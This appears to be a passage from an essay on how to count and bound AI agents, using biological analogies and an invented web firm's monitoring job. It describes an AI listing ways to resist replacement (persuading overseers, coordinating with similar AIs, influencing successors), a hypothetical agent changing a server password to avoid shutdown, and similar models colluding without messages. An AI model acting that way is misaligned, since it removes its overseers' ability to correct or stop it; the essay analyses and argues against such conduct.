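The idea that an animal extends beyond its skin depends on first treating the skin as its boundary. An AI agent has no equally obvious boundary to start from, because a provider can run one set of weights in thousands of places at once.

Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that the others stay standing if someone cuts it down, but the whole grove is also a single organism. Kulveit thinks AI systems are more like this than like people. One could count each conversation as an individual, or everything that runs on the same weights, or a series of models that keeps its name and manner through many updates. The same weights can also produce different characters, and developers could probably recreate one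 character in another model by training it on enough examples.

The choice can change the result of Turner's test. In the invented record of repairs to the monitoring job, the agent made 34 of the 40 corrections. Suppose these came from 30 sessions, none of which made more than two, and that the hosting company made its two repairs with its own agent, which ran on the same weights.

| What counts as one agent | Corrections | Share of 40 |
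|---|---|---|
| One session | 2 at most | 5% |
| All sessions with the firm's notes and permissions | 34 | 85% |
| Everything that runs on the same weights | 36 | 90% |

The monitoring job is hardly part of any agent if each session counts as an agent, but if the weights are the agent, the job is part of an agent that also works for the hosting company.

Biologists can reasonably reply that they deal with aspens by choosing the unit that suits the question. Even a beaver dam is often a family's work. Żurowski cites a study of captive Canadian beavers that normally worked alone but repaired serious damage together. For the monitoring job, the sensible unit is the sessions that share notes and permissions, because each one can act on what the others found. The problem is also smaller for Dawkins, because his rule starts from the allele. An allele for higher dams has copies in many beavers,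 and the rule doesn't require picking one of them as the real one.

This reply works less well when someone copies an agent along with its past. Arbel and colleagues point out that a person can copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Suppose the web firm copies everything for a second office. Both agents then have the server password and records of writing the monitoring job. Neither has a better claim to be the agent that the job extends. Animals don't raise this problem, since nobody can copy an adult beaver with its memories.

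Arbel and colleagues would count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. On that principle, seventeen running copies could be one agent if they consistently pursued the same ends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is hard to apply, because an agent may receive new weights, instructions and conversations until little of the original remains. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem by estimating how much computation AI systems perform instead of how many individuals there are. That could help measure the scale of AI, but the firm still wouldn't know which agent maintains its monitoring job.

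How we count agents also affects safety. In the discount-code example, models from different companies wrote and reviewed the change. If both had run on the same weights, they might have overlooked the same faults, and the firm would have been wrong to treat the review as a second opinion. Kulveit warns against safety plans that rely on AI systems opposing one another, comparing them to holding a toothpick in each hand and making them fight. A real fight is hard to stage because you know what both hands will do.

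Kulveit thinks that assuming AI systems are human-like individuals can lead to two opposite mistakes. People may overestimate how stable a system's goals are, since its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook cooperation between systems that resemble one another. He compares such systems to the underground threads of a fungus, which act together without a central mind. This comparison doesn't pass Bartha's test by itself, because the threads are physically connected and separate models are not. He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the fungus. If a system expects others with similar training to choose as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, and the systems may coordinate without exchanging messages. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment showing that it happens.

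### Organisms make themselves

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that AI systems aren't agents in the sense that organisms are. A living cell makes the proteins and membranes it is made of, and dies if it stops making them. Jaeger thinks this is why organisms can have goals of their own, whereas people supply a program's goals from outside. He adds that engineers keep software separate from the machine that runs it, while a cell's organisation can't be separated from its chemistry. He also argues that organisms must work out for themselves what matters in an open-ended world, while programs solve problems someone has already defined.

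The third difference seems the weakest for present-day agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to adapt to incomplete instructions among the features that distinguish agents from ordinary software, though it notes that agents vary in reliability. Jaeger could answer that somebody still gave the instructions.

One could object to the argument about self-making that some agents, such as Xie's Dalek and Zhao and Zhao's Enoch, already rewrite their own code, and that many organisms also depend on others. But a cuckoo chick turns the food it receives into its own muscles and feathers, while Enoch doesn't make the chips it runs on or the model it consults. A model's weights can also sit unused on a disk for a year without changing or needing food. So Jaeger is right about the difference, although it matters more for some of the biological theories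 than for others.

Dawkins' rule still holds despite this difference, since genes don't make themselves either and the cell has to copy them. Niche construction theory requires only that things vary and that their surroundings affect which of them last. The difference matters most for Turner, because an organ does something for the organism. A termite mound supplies the colony with oxygen, and the colony would suffocate without it. If the monitoring job failed, some websites would stay down for longer, but the agent would still have everything it needs to run. The agent may do 85% of the upkeep and still be more like a caretaker than an animal with an extra lung. The notes file is closer to an organ, because the agent's own work gets worse without it.

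A system with no life to protect may still protect itself. Boudry and Friederich mention, but don't assess, the argument that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. An agent told to keep customers' websites running might resist being shut down because it could no longer watch them. Kulveit asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, what it could do if developers were about to replace it with an AI trained to promote militaristic nationalism. Claude Opus's suggestions included persuading the people in charge, coordinating with like-minded AI systems and influencing its successors. It doubted that it could carry these out, and a list written on request isn't evidence of what a model would do. Kulveit's main observation is that an AI with quite different values could use nearly all the same methods.

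### Is stopping a server an injury?

Suppose the firm decides to close the rented server, and the agent changes the password to keep the monitoring job running. Someone might defend this by arguing that the job is part of the agent's body, that damaging a body is an injury, and that anyone may resist an injury. No source in biology makes this argument about AI agents, but people could easily slip into it once they call a server part of a body.

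In Dawkins' theory the phenotype is a set of effects, so something can belong to an organism's extended phenotype without being part of its body. Those effects can include things the organism has no claim to. A reed warbler's feeding can be part of a cuckoo's extended phenotype, but a person who removed the cuckoo chick from the nest would not be stealing the warbler's labour from the cuckoo. Niche construction theory gives an agent even less of a claim to a job it runs, because it treats the job as part of the surroundings, where other users have needs too.

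Turner's theory is the most tempting comparison because he calls a termite mound an organ, but he was explaining how a colony breathes. Termites seal a hole within a night, but this is a fact about their behavior, and a biologist who drills into a mound doesn't violate a right by doing so. Any moral objection to drilling would depend on whether termites can suffer or on the mound's value to other species.

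People often alter the structures that animals build. Farmers repeatedly destroyed dams in Żurowski's study area, and people had left the dams alone at only 7 of the 17 sites. Mental Floss reports that where a pond floods a road, people can instead install a quiet pipe that lowers the water without provoking the beavers to block it. To decide which of these is acceptable, one would consider the flood damage, the law and the harm to the beavers. A beaver that lost its pond might go hungry in winter, which is a serious reason to leave the pond alone and would be just as strong a reason if an engineer had built the dam.

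Clark and Chalmers' view of the mind offers a stronger reply. They suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Burning Otto's notebook does seem worse than destroying some paper. But the notebook matters because Otto needs it, and Otto is already a person whose interests count. The argument extends a moral claim he already has, so it can't establish one for something that had none. Anyone who thinks the web firm's agent can be injured has to show this about the agent itself first.

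Owning or renting a machine doesn't always give someone the right to switch it off. A hospital may own a ventilator, but it can't unplug one that a patient is using. Similarly, if AI systems turned out to have welfare, and switching off a server harmed one, the firm's rental contract might not justify doing so. But that conclusion about welfare would depend on evidence about the system's experience, and knowing who wrote or maintained the monitoring job would not provide it.

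At present, the firm rents the server and may close it. Chan and colleagues state that AI agents are not legal entities, but they note that Goldstein and Salib have argued for giving legal rights to sufficiently capable future agents. Legislators could grant such rights without deciding that servers are organs, just as a company can own a warehouse that nobody considers part of its body.

The language of bodies could also let people avoid responsibility. If the monitoring job is the agent's limb, the firm might describe the loss of a day's orders as something the agent did with its own body. But the firm deployed the model, gave it the password and chose to let the job run unattended. In a comment on *The Pando Problem*, a reader suggests that if individuality breaks down for AI systems, we should think less about whom to blame and more about designing systems that work well. The firm should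 design its systems well, but its customers would still need someone to pay for the lost orders.

### What a retired agent leaves behind

The comparison with animals is more useful as a reminder of what to look for. Żurowski found that even a large beaver lodge disappears within two or three years after the beavers leave, because nobody repairs it. If they have been gone for only about a year, other beavers may move in and quickly rebuild it. Software can last much longer without its maker. A server stays on as long as somebody pays for it, and an intruder who finds an old password can take it over, much as a new beaver family would take over a lodge.

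For the web firm's four artifacts, an inventory at the agent's retirement might look like this:

| Artifact | What may continue | What the firm has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Other agents may read it, and it may contain customers' details | Keep, edit or delete it |
| Helper script | Copies may be in use in other projects | Who repairs it when the spreadsheet changes |
| Monitoring job | It restarts websites and can still log in to the server | Stop it, or give it to a named person |
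| Web shop | The customer runs it, and the agent's old login may still work | Cancel the login and leave the shop alone |

None of these decisions depends on whether the artifact is part of the agent. The web shop is the clearest example, because the firm has to cancel the login even though it has no right to stop the shop.

To make such a list, the firm has to know what the agent made, and Chan and colleagues propose record-keeping methods that could help. They define an agent as the model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory, and they treat tools as part of its environment. Their unit for many purposes is the *agent instance*, an agent running for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools. They compare it to the number an operating system gives each running program. Two instances may share hardware, so the unit doesn't depend on finding a body.

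An *agent ID* would identify an instance and link to information about it, such as what it has permission to do. *Identity binding* would connect the instance or its actions to a person or company, as a licence plate connects a car to its registered keeper. This can help even when that person isn't fully responsible, since a manager who reviewed the work, or the company itself, might share responsibility. *Rollbacks* would help undo what an agent had done.

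Chan and colleagues apply these ideas to agents and their actions, and extending them to artifacts would be a small step. The harness could attach the agent's ID, and the name of a responsible employee, to every file, scheduled job and password the agent creates. When the firm retired the agent, it could search for that ID and review the results. If the firm had copied the agent for a second office, each copy would have its own ID from then on. The records would show which copy had last changed the monitoring job, so nobody would need to decide which was the original.

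The records would have gaps. Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identifying data from content, and that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them. Recognition is a smaller problem inside one firm, which can require its own harness to use the IDs. Even there, a script may lose its label when an employee pastes it into another program, and a lesson from the notes file may reach another agent's instructions in different words. The firm would have to find such cases by asking who had used the agent's work, the kind of question that ecological inheritance prompts.
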